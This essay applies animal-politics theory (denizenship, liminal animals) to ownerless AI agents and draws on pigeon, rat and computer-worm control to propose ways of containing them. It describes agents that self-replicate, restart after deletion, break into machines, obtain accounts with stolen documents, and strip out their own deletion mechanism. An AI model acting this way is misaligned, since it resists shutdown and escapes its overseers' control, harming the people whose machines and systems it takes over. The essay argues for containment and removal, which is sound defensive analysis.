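Cormier and Rossi, in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, summarise the 2011 version of denizenship. Denizens have a secure right to live where they are. Denizens and citizens owe each other less than fellow citizens do, which suits groups that want a looser relationship. The state must also protect denizens from stigma and exploitation, because their neighbours could easily treat a group with fewer rights as second-class.

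Donaldson and Kymlicka take the model from human politics. Their examples include the Amish in the United States, who stay out of much of the wider society, and migrants who live in a country without being its citizens. Under this looser relationship, nobody has to make buildings or trains more accessible to a city fox.

Donaldson and Kymlicka arrive at this status by rejecting two others. They reject returning liminal animals to the wild because most of these animals belong nowhere else, and moving them would take force and probably kill many. They reject citizenship because it takes trust, close contact and an ability to learn shared rules, which most liminal animals lack. The animals also show no sign of wanting citizenship, since they don't seek people's company. Both arguments assume that the animals are sentient. In their later essay, Donaldson and Kymlicka define "animals" as sentient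 beings that humans dominate because they aren't human.

In the 2025 version, Donaldson and Kymlicka turn denizenship into a way of governing a shared place, which they call a commons. Everyone who lives there is a denizen, including the people. All denizens may occupy and use the place without interference, and all have some responsibility to coordinate with the others and use it sustainably. The idea is modelled partly on Elinor Ostrom's research on how separate communities manage a forest, pasture or aquifer that they all rely on. Under this scheme, the council in Kingston, the Canadian city where Donaldson and Kymlicka work, couldn't simply build a highway that endangered the local animals or cut them off from food. But residents could still store their rubbish securely and use "hazing", which means scaring coyotes so that they keep their distance.

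A right to live in the city is therefore not a right to go anywhere in it. This limit becomes important for agents.

### What the critics say

Cormier and Rossi agree that people should mostly leave liminal animals alone, but they doubt that denizenship explains why. Unlike the Amish, a street cat can't obey the basic rules of the society around it, such as the rule against killing one's neighbours. Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves estimate that cats kill a hundred million birds a year in the United States.

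Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that any society has to balance safety against freedom, and that liminal animals are good at managing the risk of predators and would rather face it than live in confinement. Cormier and Rossi cite the number of dead birds as evidence against this skill, and reply that people could protect mice by confining the cats instead. They also doubt that an animal's avoidance of people shows a real choice, because a mouse can't become an ordinary citizen if it wants more protection, as an Amish man can.

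Cormier and Rossi's other objection concerns numbers. If too many people opted out of a society's common burdens, the society could encourage them to take part or require them to contribute more, but neither would work on rats. Donaldson and Kymlicka recommend limiting food and nesting sites, and connecting habitats so that competition, predation and dispersal keep numbers down. Cormier and Rossi point out that nobody would accept a policy of letting human denizens go hungry. They think the real reason to leave the animals alone is that people don't yet know how to intervene without doing greater harm. This reason could disappear as people learn more.

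Expósito Teixeira thinks people already know enough to help in some ways. He argues that people owe liminal animals positive assistance, such as vaccination, treatment for injuries and city planning that takes account of their interests. In his view, this follows from consequentialist ethics and from theories based on autonomy and on relationships. He also argues that liminal animals should be full members of the political community, which is more than Donaldson and Kymlicka offer them. His proposal for painless population control partly answers Cormier and Rossi, because it can spare animals the disease, violence and hunger that come with overcrowding.

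Denizenship has a different problem when the denizens are human. Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts it for liminal animals and calls the commons one of the most exciting ideas in the 2025 book. But denizens live under a government they have no part in authorising, and liberal democracies have come to regard this status as suspect for people unless it can lead to citizenship. Donaldson and Kymlicka's later scheme seems to avoid the problem for human citizens, who belong both to the commons and to a society they govern. The problem would remain for anyone who could be a citizen but belonged only to the commons.

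### An agent that may feel nothing

Denizenship protects a being's interest in staying where it is, so only a being with interests can qualify for it. In *Of Animals, Robots and Men*, Marx and Tiefensee (2015) hold that someone has a right to a thing only if having it is part of their well-being and important enough to put somebody else under a duty. They follow Donaldson and Kymlicka in holding that only sentient beings have interests of this kind. If the domain trader has no experiences, closing its account stops it from reaching its goal but isn't bad for it, so the argument for residence doesn't apply to it.

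An agent's behavior is weak evidence of whether it feels anything. Marx and Tiefensee describe Myon, a robot that measured how much energy its motors used, could tell when a push had unbalanced it, and learned to avoid situations in which people were likely to push it. They suggest that such states might serve the same function as pain. If so, they think robots might have rights unless somebody can show that the difference in feeling matters morally, and that pressing a sophisticated robot's kill button might violate those rights.

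This seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They had made sentience a condition of having interests, and that condition is meant to separate feeling pain from merely avoiding damage. If avoiding damage were enough, an agent that trades domains and avoids running out of money might already have an interest in its bank balance.

An agent doesn't gain a claim to stay just by restarting every time an administrator deletes it. In *Politics with Animals*, Cavalieri argues that people should support animals' resistance before trying to include them in politics, and she counts pigeons that refuse to leave the cities as resisting. The agent might look similar, but she describes resistance as a response to a wrong, so restarting can't by itself show that deletion wrongs the agent.

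Donaldson takes a related position in her interview with Meijer. Some critics had said that animals can't be political agents because they don't set out to change political institutions. Donaldson prefers the political theorist Sharon Krause's account, in which agency means affirming one's "subjective existence" through action in the world. This account includes baboons that have never thought about politics, but it would exclude software with no subjective existence to affirm. Donaldson also objects to theories that group animals' agency with that of plants, weather and material objects. She would presumably object just as much to grouping it with that of a program that trades domain names.

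Nobody has settled whether AI systems can be sentient. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) surveys the disagreement. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch wants precautions in proportion to the risk. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and worries about what will happen if people wrongly give machines moral standing.

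Even if Sebo and Long are right, an agent can deserve moral consideration without having a right of residence. An administrator who thinks there is a small chance that an agent can suffer has a reason not to torment it, and to save a copy before removing it if that takes few resources. She has much less reason to let it keep using her server, because she doesn't know whether running is good for it, and stopping it would be a kindness if running is unpleasant.

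The chance that an agent is sentient also depends on the model and how it runs, not on who owns it. If the agent on her server might be sentient, so might the identical agent that a shop uses to answer its customers. Losing an owner therefore doesn't strengthen an agent's claim to stay.

### An agent in a drawer

Donaldson and Kymlicka's point that liminal animals have nowhere else to live is about what removal does to them. A fox driven out of a city may well die. But if an agent runs its own weights, an administrator can pause it and copy the weights, scaffold and memory to a drive. An ordinary portable drive would hold the largest model in Air and colleagues' copying experiments. Somebody could restart the agent where it stopped, either years later or at once on a similar machine somewhere else. Unlike a relocated fox, it wouldn't need to learn where to find food.

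Removal is therefore much less serious for this agent than for the fox, even if both are sentient. An agent that uses a company's hosted model is harder to store, because the administrator can save only the scaffold and memory. If the company then retires the model, the agent loses the only thing it could run on. The argument about having nowhere else to live then has some force against the company, but not against the administrator, whose server was replaceable.

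Storage might still be a harm. If people painlessly froze a fox and never thawed it, they would deprive it of the rest of its life, just as if they had killed it. A sentient agent with an interest in continuing could object to being stored and never restarted for the same reason. But this would give it a claim to run somewhere, not to stay on the machine where the administrator found it.

Copies cause a further difficulty, because Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument is about where individuals belong. If an administrator deletes one of forty identical running copies of an agent, it isn't clear that any individual has lost its home. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the same problem about voting, and see no clear answer to how many votes an artificial person should have if it could split into many duplicates, merge them again or go back to an earlier saved version. If every copy had a right to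 stay, an agent could likewise gain more homes by copying itself.

This makes Cormier and Rossi's objection about numbers far more serious for agents than for rats. But a rat that can't find food starves, while an agent that can't get computing power just stops and may be able to start again later. Controlling numbers by limiting the supply is therefore easier to defend for agents than for animals, unless stopping is itself a harm.

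Applying residence to agents also requires deciding where they would have a right to live. A mouse's right to live in Kingston doesn't prevent a householder from keeping it out of her kitchen. Similarly, a hosting company could close one account without denying an agent's right to live somewhere on the network. But a mouse that leaves the kitchen can go to a park, a hedge or a riverbank, and computing has hardly any equivalent of these places because every chip belongs to somebody. If every owner may refuse an agent, its right to live on the network doesn't guarantee it anywhere to run. To guarantee that, some owner would have to accept the agent, and the right would become a claim on that owner's property, which pigeons rarely need.

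### Agents that can read the lease

Liminal animals owe people little, partly because they never asked to join human society and couldn't follow most of its rules. Both reasons are weaker for agents. The iLands agents constantly look for customers. The domain trader's account with a hosting company came with terms of service.

Agents can also state rules and follow them. Some of OpenAI's agents judged the attack on Hugging Face unethical and refused to join it. This may not make them morally responsible. For Marx and Tiefensee, a moral agent must be able to weigh reasons and control its actions accordingly. They think it would be a mistake to blame a highly intelligent robot for stepping on someone's foot if it couldn't understand moral demands. But an agent doesn't have to be blameworthy to keep to a lease, and if it can keep to one, there is little reason to excuse it as people excuse a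 rat.

Denizenship could also give a sentient agent too little. People made agents and made them dependent on chips and electricity, so Donaldson and Kymlicka's reason why we owe liminal animals less than we owe dogs doesn't apply. A sentient agent whose owner had abandoned it would have much the same complaint as an abandoned dog. It could ask its maker for care, which a right to be left alone wouldn't provide.

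Bauböck's warning supports the same conclusion. Permanent denizenship is acceptable for rats because they can't be citizens of a human state. But an agent that could help make and keep common rules would, as a permanent denizen, be like a migrant whom a country never allows to become a citizen. Denizenship suits beings that can suffer but can't take on a citizen's duties. Current agents follow rules better than rats do, and it is much less clear that they can suffer.

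### Membership without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could be a person, and even a fellow citizen, without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who based full membership of society on two capacities, and argue that neither requires sentience. The first is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly an idea of what is worth doing with one's life.

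A critic could add sentience as a third condition. Proponents of the first two reply that a liberal state shouldn't base membership on a disputed theory of consciousness, or inspect people's inner lives before treating them as equals. If more feeling meant higher standing, a person whose illness had dulled their pleasures and pains would be less than a full citizen, a result these proponents call "ghastly". This is a good argument against ranking people by how much they feel, but it is less persuasive against requiring that a being feel something, since the ill person would still meet that requirement.

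They consider four responses to artificial persons: add a sentience requirement, give up Rawls's account of the person, extend human rights to artificial persons unchanged, or accept them as persons and work out anew what each kind would owe the other. They tentatively choose the last. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share a constitution or deal with each other more as separate peoples do. The second arrangement would look a little like Donaldson and Kymlicka's commons, although its members would be citizens of some political community.

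None of this gives the domain trader a claim to stay. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current systems have either capacity, and they describe language models as "deeply inconstant" in turning moral understanding into action. They expect that developers would have to build the capacities deliberately. The domain trader can't change its goal, so it can't revise a conception of the good. An agent with both capacities would be a person whether or not anyone owned it, and its complaint would be more urgent if it were owned.

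Even if an unowned agent were a person, that wouldn't settle where it may run, just as a citizen's right to live in a country doesn't include a right to live in a stranger's home.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that artificial persons might not need to cooperate with humans. In Rawls's theory, people have reason to accept rules of justice because they are vulnerable, roughly equal in power and short of resources. Software that can copy itself and last indefinitely may meet none of these conditions. But unowned agents that resemble liminal animals would be a partial exception, because they depend on other people's machines and electricity.

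Marx and Tiefensee reach a similar conclusion about robots after rejecting citizenship for animals. They think a citizen must have duties as well as rights, and that it would be unfair to hold a dog to a duty it can't understand. They also deny that dogs have a stake in public cooperation. They imagine a man living alone with his dog after government has collapsed. The man is badly off without public goods, but the dog is fine as long as he looks after it. A future robot might be a better candidate for citizenship than a dog, because it might understand duties and have goals it could reach only by cooperating with the wider public.

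The domain trader passes the test about public cooperation more easily than the dog does, because it couldn't trade without registries, payment networks and a power grid. But Marx and Tiefensee's test is about whose interests would suffer, so the problem of whether the agent has interests remains.

### A licence to operate

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask what status it would be useful to give an agent, rather than what the agent is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can assign separately. Companies already have some of them, and a community could make an agent answerable for damage without giving it a vote.

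One of Leibo and colleagues' main examples is an agent, much like the domain trader, that harms someone years after its owner has died, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting a court arrest the ship itself and sell it if the owner doesn't appear. They suggest courts could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They think agents without an identifiable owner will be common and may need some form of personhood by default.

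One proposal would require an agent to register before doing business, and the registration would represent its right to operate. Of everything in these theories, this comes closest to giving an agent that feels nothing a claim to stay. But the registration would work like a trading licence. The community would grant it for its own convenience, and a court could revoke it.

Some of the precedents that Leibo and colleagues cite are troubling. Roman slave owners could limit their liability by giving a slave a separate fund to trade with, and Leibo and colleagues suggest a similar fund for agents. They also mention that legal systems treated people who had escaped slavery as quasi-persons to hold them responsible for what they did. These arrangements served the people who made the rules while doing terrible harm to those subject to them. Leibo and colleagues would say that a community can criticise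 one set of norms by the standards of another, but their approach gives no special authority to the obvious criticism of slavery, which is that it wronged human beings who could suffer. If agents might be sentient, giving them responsibilities without protection would be much harder to defend.

The bundle can also include people's duties towards an entity. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that feels the same way about an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's letters and videos. The family might object to its deletion even if everyone agreed that it felt nothing.

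An unowned agent could matter to people in this way too. If thousands of readers relied on Fagan's ownerless newsletter, their disappointment at losing it would be a reason to keep it going. But that reason would rest on the readers' interests, and another newsletter might satisfy them just as well.

Legislators may settle the legal question before philosophers agree. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. Such a law would rule out the default status that Leibo and colleagues propose, whatever its practical advantages.

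### Keeping the description without the right

An agent can live as liminal animals do and still have no claim to stay, because the description of that way of life doesn't depend on sentience. In his thesis, Expósito Teixeira defines liminal animals in the introduction, then argues over six chapters that people owe them help and political membership. Someone can accept the definition and still find that the argument doesn't apply to software.

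Donaldson and Kymlicka's liminal category includes only sentient beings, so using it for agents that feel nothing extends it beyond their theory. It might also mislead readers who know that they prefer "liminal" to words such as "pest" and "invader", which suggest that an animal doesn't belong in the city. Those readers might think that calling an agent liminal is a way of defending it. Anyone who uses the word for an agent should therefore say that it describes only the agent's way of life.

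"Synanthrope" would avoid this problem, but it means only that a species does well in places people have built. It doesn't indicate whether anyone owns a particular animal or whether the animal belongs to human society. These are two of the most useful things to know about a stray agent, so "liminal" is worth keeping despite its associations.

Part of the commons analogy also holds. The communities Ostrom studied had duties to one another about a shared aquifer, and those duties didn't depend on the water having rights. People who run computers on the same network are in a similar position, because an agent that one of them ignores may copy itself to another's machine. Even if they owe the agent nothing, they may owe it to each other to secure their servers and report what they find.

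## What each category implies for managing unowned agents

Officials who regard pigeons as liminal animals first try to limit the birds' food and nesting sites by getting people to shut bins and block ledges. They also scare the birds away from the places where they do most damage, and tolerate those that remain. Donaldson and Kymlicka recommend roughly this approach. When officials regard an animal as feral or invasive, they start with how it got there. They try to prevent the next release, look for whoever was responsible for the last one, and kill the animals already at large. Florida, for example, pays people to kill pythons.

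The first approach to unowned agents is to make it harder for them to keep running on machines and using accounts. The second is to set rules for builders, then track down any agents that escape. A government could do both. The evidence from animals and abandoned computer worms is mostly about tracking down what has escaped, and it is discouraging.

### Killing Basel's pigeons and feeding them less

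Between 1961 and 1985, hunters and trappers in the Swiss city of Basel killed 100,014 pigeons without any lasting fall in numbers, according to the animal advocacy site Wild beim Wild (2026). Tierschutz beider Basel's *Tauben in der Stadt*, a 2016 brochure by the biologist Daniel Haag-Wackernagel, explains why killing fails. If each pair raises one chick a year, the population grows by half, so people would have to kill more than half of the birds every year to reduce it. If each pair raises two, they would have to kill more birds than there were at the start. These figures seem to leave out natural deaths, which would make culling easier, but they also leave out the young birds that survive because a cull reduces competition, and the birds that fly in from other districts.

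In an English study that the brochure cites, killing 9,000 pigeons over three years reduced a population from 2,600 to 1,300. That is about seven birds killed for every one the population fell by. *Use of Fertility Control (Nicarbazin) in Barcelona* reports the same problem in Barcelona, where young birds replaced the ones the city caught and killed.

In 1988, Basel's government paid for a different programme. Its organisers asked residents to stop feeding the pigeons, saying that crowded birds suffer from stress, disease and parasites. Wardens also trapped some birds so that they wouldn't starve as food ran short, and the city provided lofts where pigeons could nest but weren't fed. Within four years, the pigeon population fell from over 20,000 to less than half that. Lucerne copied the idea, and its pigeon population fell from 7,000 to between 2,000 and 3,000 in five years.

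Neither result comes from an experiment, since nobody left a similar city alone for comparison and the organisers in Basel did several things at once. But the earlier culls help separate the effects. They killed about 4,000 birds a year, and the wardens in the new programme took less than 20% of the population each year, which would be at most about 4,000 at the start. If the population was of a similar size in both periods, removing birds at that rate had already failed for 25 years, and the obvious difference was the food. Haag-Wackernagel reports in *DBM Report 2014 2016* that his group later found that less food led to less successful breeding and then to fewer birds. He helped design the programme, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

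Pigeons that lose food don't necessarily starve. When a port on the Rhine closed, a colony that lost most of its food was healthier than one that people fed regularly, because many pairs stopped breeding. A sudden loss is worse. One old man in Basel, with a friend's help, put out up to 40 kilograms of grain a day, enough for about 1,330 pigeons. After he died in 2006, several birds starved.

The improvement also had to be maintained. By 2016 Basel had between 5,000 and 8,000 pigeons, people were again putting out large amounts of food, and complaints were rising. *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons* credits a feeding ban with the original fall, but the ban came into force only in July 2020. It has had little effect since. Police had issued eight fines by August 2024, and Bluewin's *Only eight fines issued so far for feeding pigeons in Basel* (2024) reports that the canton still had a massive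 oversupply of pigeon food. Persuading people seems to have worked better than a ban that the police could hardly enforce.

### Rats in sixteen cities

The evidence on rats covers more places but is weaker on cause. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) used public complaints and inspection records from 16 cities, with an average of 12 years of data for each. Rat numbers rose in 11 cities, fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas and St Louis. Complaints are an indirect measure, but studies in several cities have found that they match trapping results fairly well.

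Rat numbers rose faster in cities that had warmed more, had less vegetation or were more crowded. A city's wealth made no clear difference, which is surprising if money buys effective pest control. But Richardson and colleagues didn't compare control methods, so their study can't show that better bins work and poison doesn't.

An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced the rats there. New York greatly increased its use of rat poison between 2014 and 2019, but sightings rose throughout. Officials may have used more poison because the city had more rats, so this doesn't show that poison was useless, only that a large increase in killing wasn't enough while bags of rubbish stayed on the pavement. The city began requiring closed containers in some neighbourhoods in late 2023 and early 2024, and early figures suggested that complaints there might be falling.

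Richardson and colleagues doubt that most cities will ever get rid of their rats. They recommend making cities less suitable for rats and aiming for a number that residents can tolerate. They also warn against controlling rats only in rich neighbourhoods, because rats from the poor ones will keep moving in.

### What a bounty counts

Florida has fewer options with its pythons. They live in the Everglades, where taking away their food and shelter would destroy the wildlife that the hunt is supposed to protect. The remaining option is to remove the snakes themselves. Stone and Stone call the bounties "somewhat effective," which may be about the best anyone could hope for.

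A bounty programme records how many snakes were killed, not how many remain. In the English pigeon study, a bounty on each dead bird would have paid out about seven times for every one-bird drop in the population.

The same could happen with a bounty on agents, such as Fagan's. If an agent can start a new copy in an hour, a programme that pays for each deletion could pay indefinitely. But there is less reason to rely on hunters for stray agents than in the Everglades, because a stray agent occupies a server, and the server's owner can fix its weaknesses without losing anything worth keeping.

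### A worm its makers left behind

Conficker is a computer worm that appeared in November 2008. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and later through USB drives and weak passwords. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that an outsider can command.

Every day, each copy generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them. The attackers had to register only one of these names to send new orders. A group of companies and researchers worked out how the worm made its list, took control of the names first, and directed the traffic to a sinkhole, a server that recorded each attempt at contact. This largely cut the attackers off, apart from two slips in March 2009 that let them update some of the machines, and they eventually abandoned the botnet. Most of the copies kept checking for orders after that, but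 nobody was directing them.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used almost six years of the sinkhole's records to compare 62 countries. They couldn't simply count internet addresses, because a home computer in Germany typically gets a new one every day. Instead they took the average number of different addresses per hour and adjusted it for the number of broadband subscribers. In each country, infections grew to a peak, usually around the end of 2010, and then declined along a curve of this form:

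$$\text{bots}(t) = H e^{-\gamma (t - t_P)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of infected machines at the peak, $t_P$ is the week of the peak, and $\gamma$ is the rate of decline per week. The median value of $\gamma$ was 0.009, so infections fell by about 37% a year. At that rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and nearly ten years to shrink to 1% of its peak. Six years after the defenders neutralised Conficker, nearly a million machines were still infected with it.

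The defenders controlled the domain names, but cleaning each computer was up to its owner. Internet providers could tell customers about an infection or cut off their machines. Some countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, also had national centres to help. Germany's centre passed warnings to customers through their providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre.

Asghari and colleagues found that countries with these centres didn't clean up detectably faster than the others (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had a centre, so the study could have missed a small benefit, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. Still, a large benefit should have been visible. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were probably slower than most people to replace or upgrade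 their computers.

Providers may have ignored the infections because a worm that nobody controlled seemed harmless. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake. A machine that one program could infect was open to others too. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records, though the overlap was 6% when they compared the lists day by day. Two North American providers that warned their customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

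The height of the peak varied much more between countries than the speed of the clean-up did. A country's general level of computer development and its use of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in height, after an adjustment for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their software. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and clean-ups that need nothing from the user are among the best tools available. The evidence is a correlation between countries, but it fits what the providers said about customers who ignore notices.

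Microsoft also offered a $250,000 bounty for information leading to arrests over Conficker. In 2011, police arrested several people connected with fake antivirus software that the worm had installed, but infections had already begun to fall by then.

### Deleting PlugX by remote control

The people who found the PlugX worm had an option that Conficker's sinkhole operators don't appear to have used. PlugX is a family of spying software, and one version, from 2020, copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government used it. Every copy tried to reach the same internet address for orders.

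By September 2023, no server was answering at that address. Aimé and Meslay, then working for the French security company Sekoia, took it over for $7 (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Infected machines from 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses then contacted their server each day. Anyone else could have taken over the address and used the worm to read files or install programs on those machines.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from their server could trigger it. But this left infected USB drives untouched, so a cleaned computer could catch the worm again when someone plugged one in. They also wrote a program that could clean a drive, but only if it was plugged in. The program would have moved the owner's files around, which they considered very intrusive.

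Being able to send the command didn't give Sekoia the right to run it on other people's computers. The company offered the decision to national authorities and built a website where each country could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for information about infections, 22 showed interest in cleaning them, and ten went ahead, mostly with the simpler command. The campaign sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, perhaps because several machines shared an address or some were reinfected.

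In the United States, the FBI asked a court for permission. A federal rule lets a judge authorise a remote search of computers that someone has damaged without permission, if they are in at least five judicial districts. The FBI tested the command first and promised not to collect the contents of anyone's files. It waited until after the operation to tell owners, through their internet providers, so that the hackers wouldn't find out beforehand and change the worm.

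The FBI got its first warrant in August 2024 and needed nine in all before the operation ended on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. In mid-December the FBI still believed that "numerous" American machines were infected. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one machine can use many addresses, so dividing 4,258 by 45,000 would not give a success rate.

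Remote deletion is promising because it removed PlugX from thousands of machines without any action by their owners, whereas Conficker's victims often ignored direct warnings. But it required a foreign police force, a private company and a judge, and most of the countries that asked about infections didn't use it.

### How far worms resemble agents

Conficker and this version of PlugX could do only what their makers had programmed. PlugX kept calling a dead address for years, whereas an AI agent in that position could look for another source of instructions or do without one. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm worked out how to attack each machine it found, so a patch for one flaw wouldn't necessarily have kept it out. An agent that detects an upcoming deletion command could also remove the part of its scaffold that executes it.

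This suggests that an adaptable agent on compromised machines would be harder to clear than either worm. Partial removal could also favour the agents that hide best, as Boudry's critics warn.

In other ways, agents are easier targets. Conficker was small enough to sit on an old home computer for years without bothering anyone. Far fewer machines can hold an agent with its own large model, and the owners of those machines have more reason to notice unauthorized use. If an agent uses a hosted model instead, the company hosting it can cut off access. These differences follow from how agents work, but nobody has tested whether they outweigh agents' adaptability.

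The worms also give some support to the approach that starts with origins. Defenders stopped Conficker from receiving orders because they worked out how its makers built it, and they deleted PlugX using a command its makers left in it. Knowing how a stray agent was built, including which model it uses and which address it checks for instructions, could be just as useful. Finding the people responsible helped less. The arrests in the Conficker case didn't start the decline, and the FBI's account of who had used PlugX didn't by itself remove it from any computers.

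PlugX also shows a risk of kill switches, which Stone and Stone recommend for some machines. The deletion command worked because the worm ran commands from whoever held one address, which also made it dangerous. A builder who gives an agent a kill switch has to make sure they don't lose control of the switch by forgetting to renew a domain name. The switch would be safer if it could only stop the agent, not redirect it.

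The FBI's legal route might not be available for every agent. Its warrant depended on an investigation into a crime by someone who "knowingly" sent a harmful program. If an agent escaped by accident and then copied itself onto other people's computers, it isn't clear who that person would be. This is a guess about how a judge would read the law. Legislators could settle the question in advance by letting courts authorise removal without a suspect.

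### Agents that rent

The usual way to find abandoned accounts is to look for inactive ones, which won't find the domain trader. The hosting company would have to check whether a person is still there.

One way is to make credentials expire. A hosting company could issue keys that last 90 days and renew them only after a named person confirms that the service should continue. The agent controls the email account and can click a renewal link sent there, so the company has to require something the agent can't easily supply, such as an appearance in person by someone whose identity the company verified when the account opened. Stone and Stone's test for abandonment would also show whether that person can still direct the agent.

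Identity checks when an account opens would make it harder, though not impossible, for an agent to rent a second server in its own name. The agent could use stolen documents or pay somebody to sign up, just as MJ Rathbun's operator set up accounts for an agent while staying anonymous. But the authorities can question a person who rents servers for an agent, and paying that person adds to the agent's expenses. An agent that barely covers its rent could stop running because of the added expense, even if nobody finds it.

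Many legitimate services run for years without anyone thinking about them. A small clinic might have a booking system that a former employee set up, and closing its account because nobody answered an email could do more harm than the average stray agent does. A company should therefore send several warnings and then pause the service before deleting anything, since a pause is easy to reverse if an owner turns up.

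Checks by one company will mainly move agents to another company. Haag-Wackernagel says spikes and nets on buildings have a similar effect, often just sending pigeons next door. Basel's pigeon population fell when there was less food across the whole city. The equivalent for agents would be a rule that covers most of the market, though some decentralised hosts would probably refuse to follow it.

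The rule wouldn't have to cover every small server, though. Fewer companies rent out the chips that large models need, and fewer still offer the best closed models. Checks at those companies would reach many agents at once, much as more than a thousand pigeons lost their food when the old man who fed them died. But if a company made a mistake, legitimate users would lose access just as suddenly.

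Free accounts are the closest equivalent to the bread that liminal animals find on the pavement. A company that gives away computing power to attract customers could limit how much one person can collect under different names. It would want to do this anyway, because an agent that runs on free trials never becomes a paying customer.

### Agents that break in

Identity checks do almost nothing against an agent on a compromised machine, because the account belongs to a real person who has passed every check and may not know that anything is wrong. The equivalent of a rat-proof bin here is a machine that the agent can't enter.

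The lesson of Conficker is that security should depend as little as possible on the owner. Software should install security updates by default, and AI systems that people connect to the internet should come with a password already set. Passwords alone would remove much of the shelter and the supply of models that "Skynet" relies on. Updates won't stop an agent that finds a flaw nobody knew about, but they would leave it fewer machines to choose from.

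Expiring credentials, which on a rented server show that a person is still present, also help on a compromised one by limiting how long a stolen key works. A key that expires after an hour may be useless by the time another agent finds it in shared storage, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Closing old accounts helps too, because former employees' logins give an intruder access that nobody is watching.

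Deleting an agent after a break-in doesn't stop another intruder from getting in the same way, just as trapping a mouse doesn't block the hole in the skirting board. The overlap between Conficker and GameoverZeus suggests that a machine with one intruder is likely to get another, so the administrator should also close the way in, replace every password and key the agent could have read, and reinstall the system from a clean copy.

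Some owners won't do any of this, and agents can keep attacking everyone else from their machines. Providers can cut off an infected machine, and they should probably do so sooner for an agent than for a quiet worm. Finland has run a scheme to notify owners and clean their computers since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low for years. Asghari and colleagues take this as evidence that long-term effort reduces infections, although Finland differs from other countries in many ways.

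### Whether to leave any alone

A city can reasonably tolerate some rats because each can do only limited damage. A rat can chew through a cable or spread a disease, but it can't quickly learn new ways to do harm. Nobody can set a similar limit on the damage a capable agent might do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so within days of starting a security test, and a single surviving agent might make a thousand copies of itself in less time than a rat takes to raise a litter. It might also replace its model with a better one, so an agent that was harmless when somebody decided to ignore it may become dangerous later. This objection to tolerating unowned agents seems right, and it is a good reason not to copy a city's rat policy in full.

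The usual objection to eradication is that it may be impossible. Defenders knew more about Conficker than they are likely to know about most agents, and they still didn't clear it. The PlugX operation couldn't reach infected USB drives. Nobody can search every private computer, and seriously trying to would require powers that many people would find more alarming than the agents.

But this reply doesn't justify leaving an agent alone once somebody has found it. City officials leave rats they could kill because killing them costs money and more will come. An administrator who finds an unowned agent on her own server can usually stop it in minutes, or store it if it might be sentient. If people depend on its work, as they might on Fagan's newsletter, someone can take it over and be responsible for it.

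The habitat part of the liminal approach applies to agents much better than the tolerance does. People who manage networks should expect some agents to go unnoticed, so they should limit what any single account or machine can reach. They should still try to stop every agent they find, starting with those that can copy themselves or break into other systems.

The approach that starts with origins is most useful before an agent is loose. Nobody could have licensed the first rats that moved into a city, but every line of agents begins with a person who trains a model or sets up a scaffold. That person can make the agent's keys expire, prevent it from opening new accounts, and arrange for someone else to take over if they die. If the domain trader's programmer had given it a key that lasted three months, the agent would have stopped without anyone having to find it.
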